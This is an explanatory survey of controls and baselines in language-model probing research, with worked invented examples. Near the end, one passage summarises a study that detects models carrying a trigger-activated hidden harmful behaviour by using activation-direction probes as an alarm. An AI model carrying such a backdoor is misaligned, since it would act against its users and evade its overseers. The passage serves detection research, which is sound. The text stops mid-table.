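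Pimentel and colleagues ended their paper by recommending that future work define ease of extraction, and two of them attempted this a year later. *A Bayesian Framework for Information-Theoretic Probing* (Pimentel and Cotterell, 2021) measures the information available to a learner who has seen a given number of labelled examples. This quantity is zero with no examples and approaches the true mutual information as the number of examples grows without limit, or the usable information if the learner's family of predictors is too narrow. In between, it can be negative. In their experiments with very few labels, a learner using BERT's long vectors predicted worse than one using only the label frequencies. The strongest case against simple probes therefore rests on a definition that two of its proponents have since replaced with one that depends on the amount of data.

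### Do the two criteria agree?

Zhu and Rudzicz (2020), in *An information theoretic view on selecting linguistic probes*, defend Hewitt and Liang's distinction and then argue that selectivity and information gain are practically the same. Their starting point is an identity:

probe's loss = H(z) − I(z; h) + KL

KL is the penalty from the second step above, for probabilities that differ from the true ones. A low loss can therefore come from an informative representation or from a probe that fits well, and they identify these with the two sides of the supposedly false dichotomy. The algebra is correct, but a good fit can only bring the loss down to H(z | h), so a probe can't make up for missing information. The distinction does matter when a researcher compares two representations, because the one with the lower loss may simply be easier to fit.

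The equivalence proof uses loss instead of accuracy to measure selectivity, and shows that each criterion equals I(z; h) minus an error. Each error is how badly the probe fits the real task minus how badly it fits the control. The two errors differ only by constants, provided that both the random labels and the probe's predictions of them are independent of the representation.

That condition holds for a shuffled-label control but not for a control task, in which each word keeps its random label so that a probe can learn to predict it. The proof therefore treats as a constant the term that a control task is meant to measure.

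The experiments don't show close agreement either. Zhu and Rudzicz trained probes on multilingual BERT with over 10,000 settings and ranked them by each criterion. The Spearman correlation between the rankings, which is 1 for identical orders and 0 for unrelated ones, was 0.16 for English, 0.09 for French and 0.14 for Spanish. They call this high agreement because it is similar to the correlation between the accuracy and loss versions of a single criterion, which was 0.06 to 0.18. A more natural reading is that all these rankings are nearly unrelated. Belinkov nevertheless cites the paper for the claim that the criteria are "almost equivalent, both theoretically and empirically". The experiments do support some shared advice, since smaller probes and a little weight decay usually helped under both criteria.

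### Description length

*Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* (Voita and Titov, 2020) keeps the ordinary probe but changes how it is scored. In its setup, Alice has a set of representations and their labels, Bob has only the representations, and Alice wants to send him the labels in as few bits as possible. If both have the same probe, sending a label takes −log₂ p bits, where p is the probability the probe gives to the correct label. A label takes one bit when p is 1/2 and almost none when p is close to 1.

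Bob doesn't have Alice's trained probe, though, so the cost of the probe has to be included. Online coding does this indirectly. Alice sends a first block of labels without any probe. Both then train the same probe on that block, and Alice uses it to send the next block. They retrain on everything sent so far and continue until Bob has all the labels. With K possible labels and a first block of t₁ items, the total is

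L = t₁ log₂ K + the sum, over the later blocks, of each block's loss in bits under the probe trained on the blocks before it

An invented example has 800 words and four possible tags. Without a probe, sending each tag takes two bits, so sending all of them would take 1,600 bits. The words have two sets of labels, one real and one from a control task.

| Labels sent | Probe trained on | Real tags: bits per label | Real tags: bits | Random tags: bits per label | Random tags: bits |
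|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–100 | nothing | 2 | 200 | 2 | 200 |
| 101–200 | first 100 | 1 | 100 | 1.75 | 175 |
| 201–400 | first 200 | 0.5 | 100 | 1 | 200 |
| 401–800 | first 400 | 0.25 | 100 | 0.25 | 100 |
| **Total** | | | **500** | | **675** |

The two probes do equally well by the last block, but the random tags still take 175 more bits to encode because the probe needed more examples to learn them. Description length is in effect the area under the learning curve, so it includes the comparison that Zhang and Bowman made separately by retraining their probes with fewer labels.

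Voita and Titov repeated Hewitt and Liang's part-of-speech experiment on ELMo, using a probe with two hidden layers. They reported test-set accuracies.

| Representation | Accuracy: real / random tags (%) | Online code: real / random tags (kilobits) |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed word vectors (layer 0) | 93.7 / 96.3 | 173 / 302 |
| ELMo, layer 1 | 97.5 / 91.9 | 96 / 515 |
| ELMo, layer 2 | 97.3 / 89.4 | 115 / 717 |

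On the fixed word vectors, the probe is more accurate on random tags than on real ones, yet the random tags' description length is 1.7 times as long. Both results are valid, although Voita and Titov write that description length is correct here and accuracy is not. Accuracy is lower on the real tags because fixed vectors can't resolve ambiguous words, which doesn't affect accuracy on the random ones. The real tags' shorter description length shows that they were much quicker to learn.

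Code length was also more stable than accuracy. Whether layer 1 or layer 2 had the higher accuracy depended on the random seed, but the code lengths differed clearly between the two layers. Voita and Titov also tried a second method, in which Alice sends the probe's weights explicitly and training removes units that add more to the code length than they save. On layer 0, a probe that started with 1,000 units in each of its two hidden layers kept 33 and 49 for the real tags, and 214 and 137 for the random ones. Both methods ranked the layers the same way.

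Description length is less of an improvement over accuracy for comparisons with untrained networks. Using a larger corpus, Voita and Titov compared layer 1 of ELMo with a version that had random weights above the word vectors. The trained network reached 97.8 percent accuracy on part of speech with a code length of 192 kilobits, and the random one reached 95.7 percent with 294 kilobits. The random network's code is about 1.5 times as long, which they present as a large difference that accuracy fails to reflect. But its error rate is nearly twice as high, so much of the apparent insensitivity of accuracy disappears if one counts errors. The fixed word vectors needed 462 kilobits, so the random layers achieved 62 percent of the trained network's saving over them.

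Another problem is that the total depends on the number of labels. *Evaluating representations by the complexity of learning low-loss predictors* (Whitney, Song and colleagues, 2020) illustrates this with a task where the input is a string of d bits and the label records whether an odd number of certain bits are 1. One representation is a copy of the label that is sometimes wrong, and the other is the raw string. With few examples, the noisy copy gives a shorter code because the probe can use it at once. With many more than d examples, the probe can learn which bits matter, and the raw string gives perfect predictions. The rankings by description length and by accuracy therefore both reverse as the dataset grows. Whitney and colleagues propose fixing the target instead, for example by reporting how many labels a probe needs to reach a chosen loss. This suits choosing a representation for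 practical use. In a probing study, it replaces one arbitrary choice, the dataset size, with another, the target, but the researcher has to state the target openly.

Online coding only requires training an ordinary probe several times, and researchers still use it. For example, *Evaluation Framework for Highlight Explanations of Context Utilisation in Language Models* (2025) updates its probe after every ten examples.

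### Accuracy against complexity

In *Pareto Probing*, Pimentel, Saphra and colleagues (2020) train many probes for each representation instead of choosing one. They plot accuracy against complexity and keep the probes that no other probe beats on both. They measure complexity either by the size of a linear probe's weight matrix or by how well a probe fits randomly shuffled labels. Unlike the usual shuffled-label control, the second measure scores the probe on its training items, so it shows how much the probe can memorise.

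The curves show why requiring a probe to be simple is not enough. The simplest probes do best with one-hot vectors, which directly encode a word's identity, the most useful single fact about its part of speech. In English, a lookup table was 86 percent accurate. For part of speech in Basque, Finnish and Turkish, fastText and one-hot vectors beat BERT at every level of complexity on one of the linear measures.

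The representations' scores were further apart on a harder task, recovering the whole parse tree of a sentence. In English, the area under the curve was 0.57 for BERT, 0.40 for fastText and 0.32 for one-hot vectors. But in Marathi, with very little training data, fastText was slightly ahead. The choice of task seems to have mattered more here than the choice of probe.

### What a representation adds to a baseline

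Most of the comparisons so far subtract the baseline's score from the probe's, which can mislead when the two get different examples right. Suppose a baseline that uses only the word itself tags 90 words in 100 correctly, and a layer of the network encodes the correct tag only for the other ten. A probe on that layer gets those ten right, and perhaps another 20 by guessing the most common tag. The difference is 30 − 90 = −60, which looks like a failure, but a probe given both the word and the layer could tag all 100 correctly.

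Conditional probing measures this second kind of contribution. If B is the baseline's vector and h the representation, the two calculations are:

- Subtracting two scores: Perf(h) − Perf(B)
- Conditional probing: Perf([B; h]) − Perf([B; 0])

Here [B; h] is B and h joined end to end, and 0 is a vector of zeros that keeps the input the same length. In the example, conditional probing gives 100 − 90 = 10. This score measures what the representation adds to the baseline, so it isn't lowered when the representation has discarded information the baseline already provides.

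Pimentel and colleagues' information gain is also a conditional quantity in theory, because a true measure of the information in h would include everything in c(h). But they estimate it with two separate probes, and the negative gains show that the probe on h can't always recover the information in c(h). Supplying B to both probes avoids this problem.

Hewitt and Liang had left open whether ELMo's first layer represents part of speech better than the second or only makes words easier to identify. Hewitt and colleagues applied the method to this question. They trained linear probes, with ELMo's fixed word vectors as the baseline, and measured the results in bits of usable information.

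| Property | Subtracting: layer 1 / layer 2 | Conditional: layer 1 / layer 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Part of speech, 17 tags | 0.20 / 0.16 | 0.22 / 0.20 |
| Part of speech, detailed English tags | 0.20 / 0.16 | 0.21 / 0.20 |
| Dependency labels | 0.99 / 0.81 | 1.00 / 0.87 |
| Named entities | 0.24 / 0.23 | 0.25 / 0.24 |
| Sentiment | 0.18 / 0.13 | 0.17 / 0.13 |

The first layer stayed ahead on part of speech, but its lead fell from 0.04 bits to between 0.01 and 0.02. At least half of the lead apparently came from information already in the word vectors. The results for RoBERTa, a twelve-layer relative of BERT, were similar. Subtraction suggested that information about part of speech fades in the later layers, whereas conditional probing showed that only the part already available in the word vectors fades. For named entities and sentiment, both methods showed the same trend.

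Conditional probing is better than selectivity for comparing layers, because a layer can't improve its score just by losing information about word identity. It still needs an untrained baseline, since the random layers that Tenney and colleagues tested outperformed fixed word vectors and so would presumably have a positive conditional score too. One remedy would be to use the untrained network's activations as B. The joined vector is also longer than B alone, which gives the probe more weights to fit, so with few labels the extra input could lower the probe's score even if it contains new information.

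### Training on data in which the property never varies

Control datasets change what the network is trained on, whereas all the methods above take the trained network as given. If tense never varies in the task a network has learned, the task didn't require it to distinguish past from present, so the task's requirements can't explain any tense information that a probe finds.

In *Probing the Probing Paradigm*, Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy tested this with natural language inference, the task of deciding whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. The experiment on tense had four steps:

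1. From 392,702 training pairs of sentences, they kept the 69,652 in which both main verbs were in the past tense. This was the control dataset.
2. They drew a random sample of the same size from the full data, with mixed tenses.
3. They trained the same kind of network on each.
4. They trained a probe on each network to tell past from present in ordinary sentences, with different verbs in its training and test sets.

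They did the same for subject number and object number, keeping only singulars. The table gives probing accuracy for a recurrent network that averages its activations over the sentence. Chance accuracy is 50 percent. The networks started with either GloVe or random embeddings, and training updated both.

| Property | GloVe: varied / control data (%) | Random embeddings: varied / control data (%) |
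|---|---|---|
| Tense | 82.9 / 82.8 | 63.8 / 63.1 |
| Subject number | 79.5 / 78.8 | 68.5 / 69.1 |
| Object number | 76.1 / 75.5 | 63.9 / 63.8 |

Removing all variation in tense from the training task lowered the probe's accuracy by only 0.1 points. The largest drop across the four architectures and three properties was 2.6 points. An accuracy of 83 percent on tense is therefore no evidence that the network learned about tense in order to do inference. Most of the accuracy above chance came from the GloVe vectors, since starting from random embeddings instead lowered accuracy by about 19 points.

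The scores of 61 to 71 percent with random embeddings are harder to explain. Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy conclude that networks encode properties incidentally, even when the task doesn't require them. They may be right, but random features can also support scores above chance, so the scores should be compared with those from an untrained network. The control data also probably contained some present-tense sentences, since the rules that sorted sentences by tense agreed with the original probing labels only 89 percent of the time. And a network trained only on the past tense will rarely have updated its vectors for present-tense verbs, which could help a probe tell the two tenses apart.

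Training networks on an artificial task avoids some of these problems. The networks had to judge whether two strings began with the same letter, *a* or *b*, and in one version half of the strings also had a *c* inserted at random. A probe could detect the *c* well above chance, even though it was irrelevant to the task. Smaller networks kept less of this information, and enlarging the probe didn't reliably improve detection. The *c* varied in training but predicted nothing, which is closer to how most properties behave in real text.

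The result affects only the inference from "a probe finds the property" to "the network needed it for its task". The property is still present, and someone who wants to reuse the representation for another purpose may not care how it got there. The method also needs a lot of compute and data. It requires training the network again for each property, and keeping only past-tense pairs left Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy with 18 percent of their data. For a large language model, it would mean repeating pretraining on text filtered to remove the property.

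## Which controls each claim needs and what reviewers ask for

Few studies could run every comparison described so far, and some comparisons, such as retraining a large language model on filtered text, are infeasible for almost everyone. Researchers therefore have to choose which ones to run. Both founding papers advise on how to choose, but neither requires any control.

### What the two papers recommend

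Hewitt and Liang offer control tasks as "complementary to random representation baselines". Their firmest statement is that a good probe should be selective, but they set no threshold for selectivity. They note little consensus on how to design probes, and describe control tasks as diagnostic tools that they hope will help interpret results.

An untrained network and a control task can lead to very different verdicts on the same probe, as their results for dependency edges show:

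| Representation | Probe | Real edges (%) | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained network | Bilinear | 79.9 | −4.3 |
| ELMo, layer 1 | Bilinear | 89.7 | 6.7 |
| Untrained network | One hidden layer | 86.5 | −9.0 |
| ELMo, layer 1 | One hidden layer | 92.5 | −1.0 |

With a hidden layer, the probe is six points more accurate on ELMo than on the untrained network, which is good evidence that ELMo's training contributed something. But the same probe learned random behaviours slightly better than the real edges, so its 92.5 percent accuracy is weak evidence of how much the representation contributed. The first comparison tests whether training helped, and the second tests what the probe could have done alone. A researcher would have been satisfied after running only the first, but might have discarded the result after running only the second.

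Belinkov ends his review with several recommendations, which he words with different degrees of firmness:

- Researchers should clearly define the original task, dataset and model, and likewise the probing task, dataset and classifier.
- It is "important" to set upper and lower bounds.
- It is also important to "consider" proper controls: control tasks for properties of words, and control datasets for properties of sentences.
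- Depending on their goals, researchers "may want to" measure the probe's complexity (if the question is how easy a property is to extract), report the trade-off between accuracy and complexity (if they are designing a new probe), or intervene on the representation (if the question is whether the model uses the property).
- When possible, they can avoid some of these problems with probes that have no trained parameters.

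He then adds, "We do not argue that every study must perform all the various controls". The pair of bounds comes closest to a requirement of any item in the list, and it also takes the least work.

The third recommendation is to choose between control tasks and control datasets by whether the property belongs to a word or a sentence. This doesn't quite work, because control datasets don't test what the probe memorised. A study of sentences that follows the recommendation could therefore do an extra training run and still leave the probe's capacity untested. Giving random labels to a smaller unit that recurs, or keeping such units out of the test set, usually takes less compute and addresses memorisation more directly.

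Probes without trained parameters guard against memorising more thoroughly, because they learn nothing from labels. To recover a parse tree, for example, a researcher can score each pair of words by the model's attention weights or by the distance between the words' vectors, then feed the scores to a standard parsing algorithm. This works only for properties that such scores can express, and Belinkov notes that the parsing algorithm has some complexity of its own. The method also does not rule out the other rival explanations, since a simple rule that links each word to its neighbour, or an untrained network, might recover many of the same edges.

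A more recent list is stricter in some ways and looser in others. Barez and colleagues set out six standards for probing research:

1. Report control-task baselines.
2. Use the least expressive probe that will do, unless there is a reason for a more complex one.
3. Test causal relevance by intervening on the model.
4. Analyse the trend across layers as well as the best layer.
5. Distinguish between encoding a property and using it.
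6. Show that the findings are stable across random seeds and data splits.

Elsewhere in the survey they advise comparing probes with probes on random representations, but the six standards include neither this comparison nor a text-only baseline. The third standard also goes further than Belinkov, who recommends an intervention only when the question is what information the model uses. It is hard to see why a study that claims only that a property is decodable should have to test causal relevance.

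### Are any of these controls mandatory?

*Edge probing* is the study of labels attached to words, phrases or pairs of them, such as grammatical relations. According to *Implications of Annotation Artifacts in Edge Probing Test Datasets* (2023), a high score in these tests should also be significantly higher than a baseline's. The paper names static embeddings and networks with random weights as typical baselines. It does not include control tasks among them, although these had been introduced four years earlier.

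To call an untrained network or a control task mandatory at a venue, one would need to quote a rule that requires it. ACL Rolling Review, which organises peer review for computational linguistics conferences, lists common problems in papers in its reviewer guidelines and points authors to a "responsible NLP checklist" that they complete when they submit. The existence of these lists doesn't show that either includes a probing control. The same need for a quoted rule applies to the machine learning venues NeurIPS, ICLR and TMLR. Without one, the claim that a control is mandatory is unsupported, though showing that it is false would take a check of each venue's current instructions.

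Individual reviewers do sometimes ask. Feng, Ma and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Look at the Other Side*, studied whether Llama models represent word meanings better when they can attend to the words after a given word as well as those before it. They trained probes on the models' last layer to predict, for example, whether a noun is animate or how concrete a word is in its sentence. Their paper has two extra sets of experiments in its appendices, which a footnote describes as "added upon a reviewer's request":

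- control tasks with randomly sampled labels;
- a test in which the model processes the probed word alone, without its sentence.

The second request is less familiar than the first but arguably suits the study better. If the vector for "bank" by itself predicts a rating as well as the vector for "bank" in a sentence, the sentence contributed nothing to the score. The test is much like a static-embedding baseline, except that the static vectors come from the model under study, and it needs no second network or new labels.

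The main text reports a probe with hidden layers because it scored higher than the linear one. Hewitt and Liang found the lowest selectivity for this kind of probe, so the reviewer had a good reason to ask about random labels. The footnote shows that a researcher can finish a probing study without these controls and then have to add them, though one footnote can't show how often reviewers make such requests.

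### What some recent studies report

In *Layer-wise Linear Probing of an Encoder-free Audio-capable Language Model*, Rahul, Shruthi and colleagues (2026) make a tidy but narrow set of comparisons. They probed Gemma-4-12B, a Google model that takes in sound without a separate speech encoder. The model cuts the waveform into 40-millisecond frames, and a linear projection turns each frame into a vector for the first of 48 layers. They ran the model on 4,620 recordings of people reading sentences aloud. Then they trained linear probes on the projected frames and on the output of every layer to predict nine properties, including pitch, the speech sound in each frame, and the speaker's identity and dialect.

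The study compared each probe with two baselines at every layer: a predictor that always gives the most common label (or the mean, for numeric properties), and the same probe trained on shuffled labels. Nearly any signal looks impressive beside such weak baselines. The probe for speech sounds, with 57 classes, reached an F1 of 0.65 at layer 11, compared with 0.003 for the most common label and about 0.016 for shuffled labels. F1 is averaged over the classes, so rare sounds count as much as common ones.

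The study has no untrained network and no baseline that uses standard acoustic features, the audio equivalent of word counts. The projected frames partly make up for the missing acoustic baseline. A linear probe on them is roughly a linear function of the raw waveform, and it can't predict pitch at all (R² of −0.02). By layer 4 the R² is 0.93, so the early layers make pitch much easier to read. But untrained nonlinear layers might do some of this too, as Alain and Bengio's random layers did for handwritten digits. Rahul and colleagues present their results as a descriptive map of what a linear probe can read at each depth, and say that the results don't show what the model uses. Their baselines are enough for such a map, but not for the idea that the model learned to turn sound into speech sounds in stages, which a reader could easily take from it.

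Rahul and colleagues cite Hewitt and Liang for their shuffled labels, although a control task is a different control. The confusion does little harm in this study because they kept all of each speaker's recordings in one part of the data. Each speaker has one dialect region, and the probe can tell the speakers apart with 99.7 percent accuracy. If the same speakers had occurred in training and test, the probe for dialect could have recognised each speaker and recalled the region. Shuffling the labels of individual recordings wouldn't have revealed this. A control task that gave each speaker one random region for all their recordings could have measured it, but the split removes the shortcut altogether. With this split, the F1 for dialect region was only 0.25, still above the 0.035 from always predicting the most common label.

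*Probing LLMs for Joint Encoding of Linguistic Categories* (Starace, Papakostas and colleagues, 2023) includes a control task of the kind Hewitt and Liang introduced. A probe with one hidden layer tagged parts of speech from RoBERTa with 96 percent accuracy and learned 63 percent of random labels, a selectivity of 33. Starace and colleagues cite Hewitt and Liang to say that this is in line with probes accepted as valid in the literature. But Hewitt and Liang's paper sets no passing threshold for selectivity, and its results aren't comparable with this one. Starace and colleagues used 17 tags instead of 45, and they stopped training on the random labels after as many steps as the real task had needed. Random labels take longer to learn, so a longer run would probably have raised the control score and lowered the selectivity. Stopping early is still defensible if the aim is to find out what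 the probe could have memorised in that many steps.

Their main experiment tested whether categories share information. They averaged the vectors of all words that the probe put in one category, such as auxiliary verbs, subtracted this average from the vectors of other words, and ran the probe again. Accuracy on ordinary verbs fell by 53 percent. As a control, they also subtracted random vectors, which left accuracy roughly unchanged, so the fall wasn't caused merely by changing the vectors.

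These studies and those described earlier are a handful of examples, so they can't show how common each control is. That would require counting the controls used in a random sample of probing papers.

### A control for each claim

Choosing controls is easier if the researcher starts from the claim the paper will make. The table lists the four claims from the beginning in order of strength, with the comparisons that bear on each. It extends Belinkov's approach, in which the extra measures depend on the researcher's goals.

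| Claim | Rival explanation | Control that answers it | What it means if the probe fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| The property is decodable | One label is very common, or there is a mistake in the procedure | Majority class; shuffled labels with a retrained probe | There is no evidence yet that this probe can decode it. Another probe might |
| It is easy to decode | The probe learned the task from its labels, or the words alone give the property away | Control task, or a split in which no word or speaker recurs; text-only baseline with the same training data | The property may well be there, but the score doesn't show that the network made it any easier to find |
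| Training put it there | Any network of this design would pass it on | Untrained network, with many labels and with few | There is no evidence that training added anything. It may still have done so |
| The network uses it | The network carries the property along without reading it | Removing or replacing the property, compared with an equally large random change | If random changes do as much damage, there is no evidence of use. If nothing changes, the network may have another route |

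Each claim needs the controls in its own row and usually those in the rows above it. The first row is a partial exception, because memorising by the probe can undermine only the claim that the property is easy to decode.

As the last column indicates, when a control fails, the score can't count as evidence for the claim, but the failure almost never shows that the claim is false.

Researchers who use a probe only as an alarm make none of the four claims. Barez and colleagues describe a 2024 study by MacDiarmid and colleagues on models with a hidden harmful behaviour that a trigger in the input sets off. MacDiarmid and colleagues computed a direction as the difference between average activations on contrasting prompts, such as a question about whether the model is doing something dangerous, answered once with yes and once with no. Activations along this direction separated triggered from ordinary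 inputs with an AUC above 0.99. An alarm has to beat a simpler monitor that reads only the text, and it has to work on inputs unlike those the researchers had. It hardly matters whether training produced the signal or whether the model uses it.

### Amnesic probing and its random-removal control

The last row of the table needs an experiment on the network itself. Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020), in *Amnesic Probing*, remove a property from a model's representations and measure how much worse the model then does its own job. They worked with BERT, which predicts words, and proceeded like this:

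1. Train a linear probe to predict the property, such as part of speech, from BERT's last layer.
2. Remove from every vector the directions that the probe relies on. If the probe uses a single direction w, the vector h becomes h − (h·w / ‖w‖²)w, which no longer varies along w.
3. Train a new probe on what remains, remove its directions too, and repeat until a probe can do no more than one point better than guessing the most common label.
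4. Pass the altered vectors to BERT's word-prediction layer and measure its accuracy.

Removing any direction from a vector may lower the model's accuracy, so the control removes the same number of directions chosen at random. If this lowers accuracy as much as removing the property does, the drop is not evidence that the model uses the property.

Before any removal, BERT predicts 94 percent of the words correctly. This accuracy is high because the words are visible in the input, so the model mostly has to reproduce them. The last column of the table is the difference between the previous two, calculated before rounding.

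| Property | Directions removed | Probe accuracy / majority class (%) | Word prediction after random removal (%) | Word prediction after removing the property (%) | Extra damage (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dependency labels | 738 | 76.0 / 11.4 | 12.3 | 7.1 | 5.3 |
| Part of speech, 45 tags | 585 | 89.5 / 13.2 | 56.5 | 12.3 | 44.2 |
| Part of speech, 12 tags | 264 | 92.3 / 31.8 | 89.7 | 61.9 | 27.7 |
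| Named entities | 133 | 93.5 / 86.1 | 92.6 | 83.1 | 9.4 |
| Where a phrase starts | 36 | 85.1 / 59.3 | 93.8 | 94.2 | −0.5 |
| Where a phrase ends | 22 | 83.1 / 58.5 | 93.9 | 94.3 | −0.5 |

Phrase boundaries are the clearest case of a property that a probe can decode but the model doesn't seem to need at this point. The probes beat the majority class by about 25 points, yet removing the boundaries made word prediction very slightly better. Removing part of speech, by contrast, hurt word prediction far more than removing random directions did.

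Elazar and colleagues also conclude that dependency labels are important for word prediction, but their control should have made them more careful. Removing these labels lowers accuracy by 87 points, and removing random directions lowers it by 82. BERT's vectors have only 768 components, so removing 738 directions leaves the model little to work with, whatever those directions encode. When the researchers hid the words to be predicted, as in BERT's own training, accuracy was 4.67 percent after either kind of removal, which by their own rule is no evidence that the model uses the labels.

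"Amnesic Probing" includes a second control, which gives the model back the true value of the removed property and retrains the word-prediction layer. If this restores accuracy, the missing property can account for the loss. Accuracy recovered for every property except dependency labels, where it reached only 74 percent, so that removal must have taken out other information too. The paper calls this control "selectivity", but it is unrelated to Hewitt and Liang's measure of the same name. Retraining also helps by itself, since adding the property to unaltered vectors raised accuracy by three to four points, so the control slightly overstates how much of the loss the missing property explains.

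The random-removal control has the opposite weakness when a property takes up few directions. Removing 36 random directions lowered BERT's score by only a quarter of a point. Removing almost any set of directions that mattered to the model would lower it more, even if they encoded an unrelated property. A stricter control would run the same removal procedure with other labels that need about as many directions, and compare the drops in score.

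An unharmed model also does not prove that a property is unused. Barez and colleagues point out that the network may hold a second copy of the property or reach the same output by another route. The removal also erases only what a linear probe can find. These results concern the last layer, and Elazar and colleagues suggest that BERT may have used phrase boundaries earlier on. When the words were hidden, removing phrase starts and ends lowered the model's score by 0.8 and 1.5 points, more than random removal did, so whether a property is used also depends on the model's task.

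Across the six properties, the rank correlation between probe accuracy and the damage from removal was only 0.085, but six properties are too few to rule out a moderate correlation.

Activation patching is an alternative to removing a property. As Barez and colleagues describe it, the researcher runs the model on one input that has the property and one that doesn't, copies only the part of the first run's activations that lies along the probe's directions into the second run, and checks whether the output changes. This tests whether the information is enough to change what the model does, whereas removal tests whether the model needs it. Patching also needs a comparison with random directions, because copying arbitrary directions can change the output too.

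### An invented study

Suppose a company uses a language model to answer customer messages, and its researchers want to know whether the model recognises complaints. They label 10,000 messages, 30 percent of them complaints, train a linear probe on layer 20 and test it on 2,000 messages. All the numbers here are made up.

| Comparison | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|
| Always answering "not a complaint" | 70 |
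| Same probe, shuffled labels | 70 |
| Same probe, one random label per customer | 72 |
| Same probe on an untrained network | 82 |
| Word counts from the text | 86 |
| **Probe on layer 20** | **91** |
| A second person labelling the same messages | 95 |

Complaints are decodable, because the probe's score of 91 is far above the two scores of 70. Customers write more than once, so the probe might have learned who tends to complain. The control in the third row tests this by giving each customer one random label for all their messages, with 30 percent of customers labelled as complaining. The probe scored 72 on this control, so it can hardly recognise customers. If it had scored 88, the researchers should have put each customer's messages in the same part of the data and started again.

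The probe also scores five points higher than word counts, so complaints are easier to detect from the network than from vocabulary alone. It scores nine points higher than the same probe on an untrained network, which supports the claim that training contributed. If the untrained network had scored 90, the researchers could have repeated both probes with 500 labels before giving up on the claim.

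They then test whether the model uses what the probe found. The model apologises in 80 percent of its replies to the 600 complaints in the test set. It apologises in 78 percent after they remove the complaint directions from layer 20, and in 79 percent after they remove the same number of random directions. With 600 messages, each figure has a sampling error of over one and a half points. The experiment gives no evidence that the model apologises because of what the probe found, but doesn't rule it out.

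So the researchers can write that complaints are linearly decodable from layer 20, more accurately than from word counts, and that training accounts for part of this. They can't write that the model apologises because it has recognised a complaint. If they only wanted to say that complaints are decodable, the first two rows would be enough, and a reviewer who demanded an intervention would be asking for evidence of a claim they didn't make. The demand would be reasonable if their title were "Language models know when customers are unhappy", because that implies more than decodability.

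The second claim is the most fragile of the three that survived because it depends on word counts being a fair baseline. A classifier that also used pairs of words might have scored 90, which would have reduced the margin from five points to one. Researchers who have already seen the score of 91 have little reason to look for such a classifier.

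## Choices that can be made after seeing the results

In the invented study, a text baseline with word pairs and one without would both have been defensible. *False-Positive Psychology* (Simmons, Nelson and Simonsohn, 2011) calls such choices "researcher degrees of freedom". These are decisions about collecting and analysing data that have several reasonable options, and researchers rarely make all of them before seeing results.

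Simmons and colleagues used this freedom to get an impossible result from real students and a standard test. Twenty students listened to either "When I'm Sixty-Four" by the Beatles or an instrumental piece, then gave their birth date and their father's age. After the researchers adjusted for the father's age, the students who had heard the Beatles were nearly a year and a half younger than the others (p = 0.040).

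They also simulated 15,000 experiments with no real effect and 20 observations per condition, and counted how often at least one of the available analyses gave p < 0.05.

| What the researcher is free to do | False positives (%) |
|---|---|
| Test two related outcome measures and their average | 9.5 |
| Add 10 observations per condition if the first test fails | 7.7 |
| Control for gender or not | 11.7 |
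| Drop one of three conditions or keep it | 12.6 |
| All four | 60.7 |

Researchers can make these choices in good faith. Simmons and colleagues attribute the problem to researchers' desire to find an effect and to the fact that it is often unclear which decision is best. In about 30 articles from one psychology journal, the cutoff below which a reaction time counted as "too fast" varied from 100 to 300 milliseconds, and some articles used a percentage instead. Any of these rules could be right, so a researcher can sincerely defend whichever one gives the better result. Simmons and colleagues recommended fuller disclosure in 2011, and in *False-Positive Citations* (2018), Simmons, Nelson and Simonsohn stress preregistration above all.

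Gelman and Loken (2013) argue in *The garden of forking paths* that choosing an analysis after seeing the data is a problem even when a researcher runs only one. They write T(y; φ) for a test on data y with analysis choices φ. A researcher who fixes φ in advance avoids the problem. One who "fishes" computes the test for many values of φ and reports the best. The intermediate case is T(y; φ(y)), a single test whose details depend on the data. Gelman and Loken regret having used the word "fishing", because researchers who know they ran only one test then assume the problem doesn't apply to them.

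Suppose the complaint researchers look at the probe's errors and find most of them in messages of under five words. They exclude these messages, reasoning that nobody could tell whether "still waiting" is a complaint. If the errors had been in long messages, they would have excluded those instead, because long messages mix several topics. They run only one analysis and have a good reason for it, but they would have found a reason to remove the errors wherever they occurred.

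Gelman and Loken write that choices made after seeing the results matter much less when effects and samples are large and measurements are precise. Such choices are therefore unlikely to explain a probe's 50-point margin over chance, but they might explain a five-point margin over a text baseline.

### Choices on both sides of the comparison

| Choice | Some defensible options |
|---|---|
| Layer | The last, the middle, the best on some data |
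| Token position | End of the prompt, end of the response, every token |
| Pooling | Mean or maximum over tokens |
| Probe type | Logistic regression, difference of means, a small neural network |
| Regularisation | Any strength of weight decay, any number of hidden units |
| Metric | Accuracy, AUC, F1, selectivity |
| Prompt | Any wording that elicits the property |
| Exclusions | Short texts, ambiguous items, items the model answers wrongly |
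| Which baselines to run | Word counts, static embeddings, an untrained network |
| How hard to tune them | Default settings, or the same search as for the probe |
| Which to report | All of them, the strongest, the most familiar |

A few choices can produce many possible probes. *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (2026) first picked five layers, then compared three probe types and three ways of choosing tokens at each layer, which makes at least 45 combinations.

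Some of these choices change the results a lot. *Grounding Probes* (2026) detects hallucinated answers from the activations of a second model that reads them. Across four such models, a probe scored about 0.52 on the last token of the prompt, 0.63 to 0.70 on the second-last token of the response, and 0.73 to 0.80 on the average over the response, at the best layer. The first had little chance because the prompt ends before the answer begins, but the other two are both reasonable choices. In *Scaling Laws for Safety Probes* (2026), moving from the last layer to the best one lowered the probe's error by 0.018 to 0.085, while adding a hidden layer to the probe made no measurable difference.

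Earlier studies don't settle whether a probe should read the last token or combine several, so a researcher can cite a precedent for either. Averaging over tokens worked best in *Grounding Probes*, but *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions* (2026) found that taking the maximum over tokens was worse than reading the last token in every case, at least for directions fitted at the last token. In *Scaling Laws for Safety Probes*, the last token was best with 100 labels, and a learned weighting of the last several positions was better with 10,000.

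### A gap of five points from nothing

Suppose a probe has a true accuracy of 80 percent at each of 12 layers, and five baselines also have a true accuracy of 80 percent. The network's activations therefore offer no advantage. The researcher scores everything on 500 test items, so each score has a standard error of

√(0.8 × 0.2 / 500) = 0.018, or about 1.8 points

If the true value is 80, chance will put some scores above it and others below. On average, the highest of 12 independent, normally distributed scores is 1.63 standard errors above the true value, and the lowest of five is 1.16 standard errors below it.

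| What the researcher reports | Probe (%) | Baseline (%) | Average gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A layer and a baseline fixed in advance | 80.0 | 80.0 | 0 |
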